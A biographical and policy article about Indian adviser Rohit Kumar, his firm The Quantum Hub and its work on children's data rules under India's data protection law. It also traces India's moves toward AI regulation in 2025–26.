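# Rohit Kumar of The Quantum Hub: career, firm and route to AI governance

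## Education, work in Parliament and the youth organisation YLAC

Rohit Kumar is an Indian public policy adviser and a founding partner of The Quantum Hub (TQH), a policy research and advocacy firm in New Delhi that is unrelated to quantum computing. He and Aparajita Bharti founded the firm in 2017. Before that, Kumar worked at a research body that briefs members of the Indian Parliament, headed policy and research for one member, and studied at Harvard. He and Bharti also started Young Leaders for Active Citizenship (YLAC), an organisation that teaches young people how governments make policy. Published profiles of Kumar agree on this outline but give almost no dates, so the order of events has to come from other evidence.

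### IIT Bombay and PRS Legislative Research

Kumar studied at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay and the Harvard Kennedy School. *Rohit Kumar*, his contributor profile on IDR, an Indian site about the development sector, lists both schools but gives no subjects, degree titles or years. *60 young Bengalureans gear up to work with MPs*, a Citizen Matters news item about YLAC, describes him as a public policy graduate of Harvard. More than one Kennedy School degree would fit that description.

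Bhargava's *Want to make a difference in politics?* gave Kumar's age as 35 in August 2019. He would therefore have been born in 1983 or 1984 and, if he entered IIT at the usual age, would have graduated around 2006. His earliest dateable work is from 2010, and the profiles do not cover the years between graduation and then.

By 2010 Kumar was at PRS Legislative Research (PRS), a Delhi body that explains bills and policy questions to members of Parliament (MPs). PRS is an independent non-profit that dates from 2005, according to Singh's *LAMP Fellowship 2026–27 by PRS Legislative Research (Stipend Rs 23,000)* (2025). MPs need such help because they have a lot of work and few staff. Parliament passes about 60 bills a year on average, on subjects from food security to criminal law, according to PRS's *The LAMP Fellowship*. Parliament has its own library and reference service, but PRS's *How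 MPs can do house work better* says that the service is short of resources and that research help inside Parliament is limited. PRS has an interest in saying so, because it supplies such help. But Sood and Krishnakumar, in *Want a political internship?*, a report for the news agency IANS, also treated legislative assistants as new to India, an idea that MPs were borrowing from Western parliaments.

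PRS started the Legislative Assistants to Members of Parliament (LAMP) fellowship in 2010 to fill that gap. The first class had 12 young graduates, and the programme now places more than 40 a year. Mathrubhumi reported that each fellow works full-time for one MP for 10 or 11 months, from the monsoon session to the end of the budget session. Kumar worked on the research side of PRS and Bharti was one of the first fellows, which is how they became colleagues.

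Kumar's writing for PRS Legislative Research gives the best dates for this part of his life. The PRS blog has 22 posts under the first name Rohit, a few of them with co-authors. The oldest cover events of 2010, such as the arrest of the president of the Medical Council of India and the government's decision to deregulate petrol prices. The newest previews the presidential election of July 2012. The first name alone is weak evidence that he wrote them, but *Vital Stats*, Kumar and Malik's PRS summary of the budget session that ended in May 2012, gives his full name in the same period. So Kumar was at PRS from about 2010 to at least mid-2012, which matches IDR's "a few years".

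Kumar wrote as a generalist, with posts on railway budgets, the Arms Act, piracy off Somalia, state taxes on goods, the anti-corruption ombudsman bill and party numbers in the upper house. None was about the internet or personal data.

### Jay Panda's office and the Harvard years

Kumar's other job in Parliament was as head of policy and research for Baijayant "Jay" Panda, an MP from the eastern state of Odisha. According to the *Parliament* page of his website, Panda first entered Parliament in 2000 and has served five terms across the Rajya Sabha (upper house) and the Lok Sabha (lower house), with a break before the latest. When Kumar worked for him, Panda belonged to a regional party, the Biju Janata Dal.

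Panda stood out for private member's bills, which are bills introduced by MPs who are not ministers. Panda introduced 21 in the Lok Sabha of 2014 to 2019, against a national average of 1.8, according to PRS figures cited by ThePrint. Panda also asked 457 questions, against an average of 253, but joined only 18 debates, against an average of 58.5. The office's output was mostly the written work that researchers prepare.

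No profile describes what Kumar did there day to day. The nearest guide is PRS Legislative Research's *About the LAMP Fellowship*, which lists a fellow's duties as drafting questions to ministers, writing speeches, preparing matters for the MP to raise in the house and drafting private member's bills. PRS warns applicants in *Role of a LAMP* that the mix varies between MPs' offices. A head of policy and research would presumably direct such work as well as do it.

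It is unclear whether Kumar worked for Panda before or after Harvard. IDR lists his jobs and degrees in separate sentences. EducationWorld, an Indian education magazine that profiled the founders in July 2017, does much the same, and neither gives a year for the job with Panda or the Harvard degree. Both almost certainly fall between mid-2012, when the PRS posts stop, and mid-2016, when YLAC ran its first course, which is enough time for them in either order.

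The order matters because Panda was active on internet law in those years. Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, India's main law on computers and the internet, made it a crime to send a "grossly offensive" or "menacing" message, or to spread false information to annoy or insult. The penalty was up to three years in prison, and police had used the section to arrest people over tweets and Facebook posts. Rediff's *BJD MP moves private member's bill to amend Sec 66A* (2012) reported that on 29 November 2012 Panda submitted a bill that would have reduced the section to a rule against spam.

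In a statement published with the draft, Panda argued that nobody could define words like "menacing", and that a threat carried three years in prison if sent by email but two if spoken. The extra year also allowed police to arrest without a warrant, which Indian criminal procedure permits for offences that carry three years or more. Panda's draft dropped the clauses on offensive and false messages and replaced prison with a fine of up to one crore (10 million) rupees for unsolicited or disguised commercial messages. The bill could not come up before the following February, and he offered it as a further chance to challenge the section if the courts and the government did nothing. The Supreme Court struck the section down in 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*.

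In the meantime, Panda introduced two bills to amend the same Act, recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Introduction of the Information Technology (Amendment) Bill, 2013* and *Introduction of the Information Technology (Amendment) Bill, 2014*. Both titles refer to section 2 of the Act, which the 2012 draft also amended, so these were probably versions of one proposal.

If Kumar went straight from PRS to Panda's office, he could have been there for the first draft. If he left for Harvard in the autumn of 2012, he missed that draft and could have been there only for a later one. No source records him working on any of the drafts.

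Panda's two privacy bills both fall outside Kumar's likely time in the office. Jay Panda's website lists a bill on unsolicited telephone calls and privacy from 2009, before the first of the PRS posts. The more ambitious bill, the Data (Privacy and Protection) Bill, reached the Lok Sabha on 21 July 2017. According to SFLC.in, a digital rights group, it would have created a right to privacy, required explicit consent before anyone processed personal data, given organisations seven days to tell people about a leak and set up an independent authority to hear complaints. India passed a general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, only in 2023.

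Kumar probably did not work on the 2017 bill, although his later writing might suggest he did. By then YLAC was a year old, and EducationWorld was already describing his job with Panda in the past tense. *Response to White Paper on Data Protection Framework for India* (Panda, Saran and colleagues, 2018) names Panda as the bill's author and mentions no one else.

### Aparajita Bharti before YLAC

Bharti came to policy from business studies. Mishra (2011) interviewed her at 21 for an article that was reposted on a blog about engineering colleges. She had just spent a year as legislative assistant to N.K. Singh, a Rajya Sabha member from the Janata Dal (United) party. She wanted to become a politician and planned to study at the London School of Economics, but according to later profiles she went to Oxford instead. After a fellowship at the Tony Blair Faith Foundation, she joined the first Master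 of Public Policy class, of 38 students, at Oxford's new Blavatnik School of Government in 2012.

According to the Blavatnik School of Government's alumni profile *Aparajita Bharti*, she then returned to India to join Snapdeal, an online retailer, as its link with government. She met ministers and drew up recommendations for the national policy on e-commerce. The school's *Corporate Citizens Gurgaon initiative launched* describes a citizens' campaign she started about roads, sanitation and street lighting in Gurgaon, a business city next to Delhi. The dated evidence suggests that Bharti worked on technology policy before Kumar did. His PRS writing did not cover the subject, and his work for Panda is too poorly documented to show whether it did.

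### Young Leaders for Active Citizenship

Kumar and Bharti designed YLAC in 2015 and ran its first course in June 2016. Kumar told EducationWorld that their time at PRS and with MPs had shown them how little most young people in Indian cities knew about the country's social and economic problems. He wanted a programme that taught through practice and pushed participants to act in their own communities. Bharti told the Blavatnik School that many Indians with privilege would like to do something useful with it but do not know how, and that middle-class families tend to avoid dealing with the government unless they must. YLAC therefore aimed particularly at young people from better-off families.

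The price of the first programme fits that aim. By 2017, the High School Achievers Programme cost 28,000 rupees per pupil for three to four weeks. By comparison, a LAMP fellow's stipend for 2026–27 is 23,000 rupees a month. The programme took pupils from classes IX to XII (the last four years of school), who attended classes and then joined projects at non-governmental organisations. EducationWorld reported 85 pupils in Delhi and Mumbai in the summer of 2017.

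The second programme, Policy in Action, drew more directly on the founders' experience. It taught university students and young professionals how laws are made and had them work on a live project for an MP. It was in effect a month-long version of LAMP. The first round started in Delhi on 24 September 2016. Yadav's *YLAC Offering Live Projects with MPs* lists six participating MPs, including Panda, Supriya Sule and Anurag Singh Thakur. Fifty-five people took part.

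YLAC held a second round in Bengaluru, choosing 60 participants from more than 250 applicants, according to Citizen Matters. Teams of four or five worked for seven MPs on questions that Kumar said would range from the reform of election funding to ways of drawing tourists to the city. Citizen Matters also reported, without giving a number, that many of the Delhi participants had already gone to work for lawmakers or think tanks. Its article reads much like a press notice.

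YLAC's advisory board included Panda, the MP and writer Shashi Tharoor, and Michael Walton of the Harvard Kennedy School. Panda was also Kumar's former employer and one of the MPs who gave YLAC's students work. His office and YLAC ran events together, including a policy workshop for more than 100 people in February 2017, held with Delhi University's management faculty. According to *Youth Interactions* on Panda's website, Kumar represented YLAC there and led the session on "Interaction between technology and policy". This is the earliest dated sign of Kumar taking up technology as a subject, and he and Bharti founded TQH the same year.

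Technology later became a large part of YLAC's teaching. Its Digital Champions programme trains high-school pupils to deal with misinformation, loss of privacy and other online risks. Omidyar Network India, an investment group backed by the family of eBay's founder, provided the first funding, for a pilot in 30 affordable private schools. India Education Diary's *Zoom Supports Expansion of Digital Champions Program* reported that the 2021 pilot covered 31 schools in nine states, with more than 4,500 pupils.

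The video-call company Zoom then agreed to support an expansion to over 50,000 pupils in ten states, with translations into Hindi and other Indian languages. That figure was a target in a company announcement, which included no measure of what the first 4,500 pupils had learned. Zoom's money was to go especially to schools whose pupils were the first in their families to get an education, whereas the teenagers in 2016 had paid fees.

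YLAC is still running. Give's *Young Leaders for Active Citizenship*, an entry in an Indian directory of social organisations, lists Digital Champions and a network of school "Equality Clubs", where pupils discuss privilege and stereotypes. It mentions former participants in India and Nepal, classes YLAC as a for-profit private limited company, and still names Kumar and Bharti as co-founders in its leadership team. Favikon's *Young Leaders for Active Citizenship (YLAC)*, a weaker source because it is a machine-made summary of the organisation's social media, also lists Policy in Action and an "Artivist" fellowship.

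## The Quantum Hub: founding, business and technology practice

Kumar and Bharti started TQH a year after YLAC's first course, to advise clients who want a say in government policy. According to Nyaaya's *The Quantum Hub*, an entry on an Indian legal information site, the founders set it up as a consulting firm, and it works for private and public clients. Bharti had already learned how a company's policy team works during her summer project for the Blavatnik School of Government, at the mining company Rio Tinto in London.

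### What the firm sells

TQH's customers are businesses, development organisations and policymakers, according to IDR's *The Quantum Hub Consulting*. The Quantum Hub's *Manager, Public Policy*, a job advert from May 2025, gives the fullest account of what they buy. The firm tracks bills and rules for its clients, helps them work out a position early, and then plans the communications, partnerships and advocacy to promote it. Managers look after client relationships, design advocacy strategies, and deal with government and the press. They also present research to policymakers and run in-house research projects, which the firm sees as a way to build its reputation in new policy areas.

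No published source describes how Kumar and Bharti divide the work. Kumar's only article in IDR, from February 2021, is about designing policies for women's economic empowerment, while Bharti is the first-named author of TQH's best-documented technology paper. Two bylines are too few to show that they run separate sides of the firm, and Kumar has also written a good deal about technology in newspapers.

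There are also no independent figures for TQH's revenue, staff numbers or ownership. Most of what is known about its clients comes from the firm and people who have worked there. In the advert, The Quantum Hub claimed policy assignments for "several tech majors" without naming any, but it named four industry bodies it works with, including NASSCOM, which represents Indian software companies, and the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI).

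The firm is more open about its social policy partners, who include the World Bank, UN Women and the Gates Foundation. *Sohinee Thakurta*, a profile by the business school IIMA, gives examples of a former senior policy analyst's work at the firm. Thakurta handled logistics for a UN Women training programme for more than 300 women in politics, helped run a forum on women's economic empowerment in two states and organised the release of a report on women in corporate leadership that TQH wrote with LinkedIn. The two practices overlap in places. Feminism in India's *Garima Agarwal* describes Agarwal as a TQH policy analyst who covers gender, labour participation and the digital economy.

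### The technology practice

TQH's technology work covers most of the subjects that Indian regulators and internet companies have argued over in recent years. The firm's advert lists data protection, intermediary liability (when a platform is legally responsible for what its users post), digital competition, AI regulation, telecom, financial technology and digital public infrastructure. Digital public infrastructure means shared systems, such as India's digital identity and payment networks, on which government and businesses build other services.

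Deepro Guha, an associate director, has led much of this work. The Tech Policy Press page *Deepro Guha* credits him with research and advocacy on online gaming, digital competition, digital public infrastructure, intermediary regulation and payments. He previously worked at the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas and argued cases before the Supreme Court and the Delhi High Court. No source names a head for data protection or children's safety. The closest thing to a list of those responsible is the author line of TQH's late 2023 paper on how India should protect children's data. It names Bharti, manager Sidharth Deb, and analysts Nikhil Iyer and Rhydhi Gupta, but not Kumar.

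### The 2023 paper on children's data

The paper dealt with a duty that Parliament had created that August in the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act). The Act regulates "data fiduciaries", the companies and other bodies that decide why and how to process personal data. Section 9 requires a data fiduciary to get "verifiable consent" from a parent before processing any personal data of a child, and bars it from tracking children, monitoring their behaviour or aiming advertising at them (Indian Kanoon, *Section 9 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023).

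The duty is broad because the Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. *Scroll, swipe, shield*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasts this with European law, which lets countries choose an age between 13 and 16, and with the American children's privacy law, which covers those under 13. A 17-year-old in India would generally need a parent's permission even to open an account that requires only an email address.

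According to DPDP Wiki, a reference site on the law, the government can exempt certain kinds of organisation or certain purposes. It can also set a lower age for a particular company if it decides that the company handles children's data in a "verifiably safe" way. The Act left the method of verifying consent to later rules, and TQH published its paper while the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was drafting them.

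TQH mainly opposed requiring every service to demand the same documentary proof of age. ThePrint's *Delhi think tank suggests how to keep kids safe online* (2023) gives the argument in some detail. TQH argued that when companies collect identity documents or card details, the data can be stolen or misused. Such checks also exclude families who lack the documents or skills to complete them. The paper cited a national survey from 2020–21 in which fewer than 40% of Indians knew how to copy or move a file on a computer, and the share was lower in rural households. Parents are also poorly suited to act as gatekeepers if they share one phone with their children or would prefer their daughters to stay offline.

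The paper also argued that supervision can do harm. It cited Danielle Citron, a privacy scholar at the University of Virginia, who argues that constant monitoring can hold back children's development, and other research suggesting that monitored children explore and learn less online. It noted that American courts had ruled against strict verification mandates for restricting adults' freedom to browse and speak.

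Bharti and her co-authors proposed matching the age check to the risk. A service would consider what data it processes, why, and how dangerous that is to children, then use the method that does the least harm to children's access, fairness and safety. By that logic, a homework app might need only a light check, while an app that lets strangers message children would need a stronger one. One possible method was facial analysis, in which software estimates a person's age from an image of their face.

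MeitY would write a code of practice with companies, parents' associations and children's organisations. Each platform would be encouraged to publish an assessment of the risks its data processing poses to children and how it addresses them. It would then choose its own method of checking age, in line with MeitY's guidance. The Data Protection Board, the regulator that the Act creates, could hold the platform to what it had published.

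### Objections to the proposal

Some of the paper's own evidence counts against its solution. It cited regulators in France and Australia who had found that no existing age-check technology was at once reliable, open to the whole population and respectful of privacy. That is a good reason not to impose one method on everybody. But the finding applies to facial analysis as much as to identity documents, so a high-risk service that can choose between methods still has no sound one. Matching checks to risk can at most keep the intrusive ones away from services that do not need them.

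Facial analysis affects adults' privacy as well as children's. A company that wants to know which of its users are children has to check all of them, as *Age Checks or Privacy Wrecks* (2025), an article in an Indian law journal, noted of the government's draft rules. If the check is a face scan, every adult user has to submit to one. How much this harms their privacy depends on whether the company keeps the images and what else it does with them. In March 2025 the MP Tiruchi Siva asked in Parliament whether MeitY had assessed the privacy risks of identity uploads and biometric checks, as recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Mechanism to verify age of social media users* (2025).

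Biometric Update's *Parental consent, age ranges are flaws in India's data privacy act* describes a paper that shares TQH's doubts about parents' digital skills but rejects both identity checks and age-assurance tools, because either could lead companies to collect too much data.

Facial analysis also fits the Act badly. It only estimates age, while the law sets a cutoff at the eighteenth birthday, so a service would have to either let many 17-year-olds through or still ask young adults for documents. And a face scan cannot show who somebody's parent is.

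The self-assessment is probably the weakest part of the proposal. A platform that loses sign-ups with every extra step has a reason to rate its own risks as low and pick the lightest check. As a safeguard, TQH proposed publishing the assessments so that outsiders could compare a platform's claims with its conduct. This could work only if outsiders can see enough of the platform's data processing to catch a false claim and the Board then acts on it.

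### How the final Rules compare

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft rules in January 2025 and final ones that November. Under Rule 10 of the *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), a company must check that the person claiming to be the parent is an adult whom the authorities could identify if the law required it. The company can use reliable identity and age details that it already holds. Otherwise, the parent can supply such details or a "virtual token", a digital substitute for the details issued by an authorised body. Parents can also use a government-approved digital locker, an online store for official documents.

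This partly matches what TQH wanted, since a parent who is already a verified user need not upload a document again. But every route requires an adult's identity and age details, and rule 10 applies the same standard to a homework app and a social network. Estimating the parent's age from their face would not be enough on its own, because it would not make the parent identifiable.

Rule 10 is much vaguer about the child. It sets out no method for finding out that a user is under 18, and in all four of its worked examples the child or the parent volunteers this. Biometric Update's *Draft Indian data protection rules set vague age assurance, consent requirements* had pointed out the same gap in the January draft. The gap remained in the final text, and in April 2026 the law firm ELP still treated it as an open question. According to ELP's *Verifiable consent for processing personal data of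 children under the DPDP Act* (2026), the Act does not forbid companies to rely on a date of birth that users enter themselves, but that may not be enough. Platforms therefore have some freedom to choose an age check, as TQH proposed, but without the guidance that was supposed to come with it. Rule 10 also does not require proof that the consenting adult is the child's parent.

Where the Rules distinguish between services, the government decides the categories. Rule 12 exempts listed classes of organisation and listed purposes from the consent duty and the ban on tracking. Mondaq's *4 learnings on age-gating from India's draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* explained that the classes in the January draft included clinics, schools and crèches, within limits tied to health, education and safety. This takes some account of risk, but by type of institution, so rule 12 does not exempt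 an online service outside the list even if it is harmless.

Rule 13 has something like TQH's risk assessment. It requires a yearly data protection impact assessment and an audit, with the main findings going to the Board. But it applies only to "significant" data fiduciaries, which the government designates, and is not specific to children. It also does not require publication, on which TQH's scheme depended.

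The overlap does not show that TQH influenced the Rules, and no source traces any provision to TQH. The power to exempt organisations was already in the Act when the paper came out, and the consultation received 6,915 submissions, according to PIB, the government's press office.

Rule 10 takes effect only on 13 May 2027, according to DPDP Wiki's *Rule 10* (2025), and the argument over it has continued. In *Addressing the White Elephant in the Room*, written for the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, Menon and Karanth object that a privacy law will now make platforms collect more sensitive data. In *What India's Online Child Safety Rules Must Get Right*, Kennedy (2026) accepts that young children need parental guidance but thinks consent becomes a problem when it is the only way to get access. By late November the Supreme Court was examining minors' access to social media, according to Hindustan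 Times' *Who protects children already online?* (2026).

### Client work and public advice

TQH publishes recommendations on how India should regulate technology companies, some of which are its clients. ThePrint called TQH a "think tank" when it reported on the children's paper, and did not mention the firm's clients, its commercial interest in the subject or who had paid for the work.

SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, documents the wider concern in *Big Tech Lobbying in India*. It looks at the Digital Competition Bill, a 2024 proposal to restrain the largest platforms before they abuse their power. SOMO found that large technology companies had financed consultancies and think tanks whose events and reports repeated the companies' arguments, which the companies could then cite as support. One research centre that criticised such laws did not disclose in its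 comments that it took money from Amazon and Meta. The government withdrew the bill in August 2025.

SOMO does not mention TQH, and nothing shows that TQH took part in that campaign. TQH is linked to it indirectly, through its work on digital competition and its collaboration with IAMAI, which opposed the bill and whose members include Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Uber.

The case against a universal document check in the children's paper is well supported outside TQH, because critics such as Menon and Karanth have raised similar problems with the law. IAPP's *Advocates study India's approach to child privacy in DPDPA* (2023) noted that YLAC released the paper jointly with TQH, and the position also has a history within YLAC. YLAC had earlier held a panel with ThePrint on the 2019 data protection bill. According to ThePrint's *How Personal Data Protection Bill treats privacy of children's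 data*, the panel's premise was that a consent age of 18 could limit children's access to the internet. The proposal that platforms assess their own risks and choose their own checks calls for more caution, because it most directly affects the interests of TQH's technology clients.

The Quantum Hub describes YLAC as its "policy learning arm", through which it helps MPs, state legislators and ministries with research on legislation. The firm expects its managers to support YLAC as well as look after clients, so the same person could advise a technology company on a bill and help an MP's office study it. No source reports that this has happened or that a client has gained from it.

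TQH does not appear to have answered the concern in public. Its advert openly describes the firm's advocacy for technology companies and distinguishes client work from in-house research, but gives no rule for keeping the two apart. It is not known whether the children's paper was an in-house project or a commission.

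## Kumar's newspaper writing and the move into AI governance

Kumar's views on AI regulation are not known. Brief searches for his name in The Indian Express, The Hindu and Hindustan Times found no articles by him on any subject. The searches did not cover The Economic Times or Mint, so he may have written articles that they missed. But there is currently no evidence for the earlier statement that he has written a good deal about technology in newspapers. No interview or panel remark by him on AI has turned up either.

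### Kumar's signed work and TQH's work on AI

The one signed article from Kumar's years at TQH is *How can policies for women's empowerment be more impactful?*, which IDR published on 5 February 2021. It argues that policies for women's economic empowerment need a "gender lens" to succeed, meaning that policymakers should consider how a policy will affect women and men differently.

Neither that article nor his earlier PRS writing dealt with technology, and only the title of his 2017 session on the subject survives. It is therefore impossible to say when he took up AI or how much he has worked on it himself.

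Kumar's clearest connection to AI governance is through his firm, TQH. Its May 2025 job advert lists AI regulation among its subjects but does not give the firm's position on it. Rhydhi Gupta and Sidharth Deb, who co-wrote TQH's paper on children's data, have also written an article on children in AI regulation. The article gives their view, which Kumar may or may not share.

### From voluntary guidelines to a proposed law

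Indian policymakers were debating whether the country needed new AI rules before TQH published that advert. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, examined the views of government, industry and civil society on the question.

The government at first chose a light approach. MeitY outlined a set of principles in January 2025 and released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November. According to *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners, the Guidelines combine new institutions, voluntary measures and "techno-legal" instruments, which build legal requirements into the technology. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) describes seven guiding principles, or "sutras", and an approach that puts innovation ahead of restraint. The Guidelines recommend three new bodies: an AI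 Governance Group, an expert committee on technology and policy, and an AI Safety Institute.

The government used existing law where it wanted binding rules. In February 2026 it amended the Information Technology Act's rules for online platforms to cover realistic AI-generated content, including deepfakes. Platforms must remove such content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. The amendments exempt routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. The government has also proposed labels that stay visible for as long as synthetic content is on screen.

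By the summer, officials were saying that this might not be enough. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reported that S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, thought existing law had so far coped with early concerns such as deepfakes, but that the time had "probably" come for separate legislation. He said the ministry could prepare a draft but would not predict when a law might follow. In June the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had made a similar case, noting that the current law was written well before the rapid rise of AI. He said the government was talking to industry and would try to balance innovation and regulation.

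On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. It would be the foundation of a techno-legal framework for regulating AI, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* listed AI safety, psychological risks, skills training and inclusive development alongside deepfakes in the planned scope, and reported that Vaishnaw wanted technology companies to bear much of the responsibility for preventing harm.

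Two weeks later the minister, Vaishnaw, argued more firmly for a law, saying the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that called for legislation, but he said only that the paper would come in the "coming weeks" (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). It had still not appeared on 6 December, about four weeks after the original deadline. MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)).

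No response to these plans from Kumar or TQH has turned up. This is weak evidence about their views, because the ministry has not yet published a paper for them to answer.

### Kumar's place in the debate

Without a statement from Kumar, it is unclear whether he supports a general AI law or thinks existing law is enough. The closest guide to the firm's thinking is its 2023 paper on children's data, which Kumar did not co-write. The paper's principle of matching safeguards to risk could fit either position.

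Some supporters of a law also want rules that depend on risk. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that what an Indian AI law says matters more than whether it passes. Pattanaik would borrow the EU AI Act's risk-based design, which places stricter duties on more dangerous uses, and learn from Europe's mistakes. The law would also build on India's digital public infrastructure and hold the state to the same standard as business.

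An opponent of a new law could apply the same principle through voluntary codes and existing regulators. The children's data paper discusses how to apply an existing law, not whether to have one, so it does not settle whether TQH would prefer a new law for AI.
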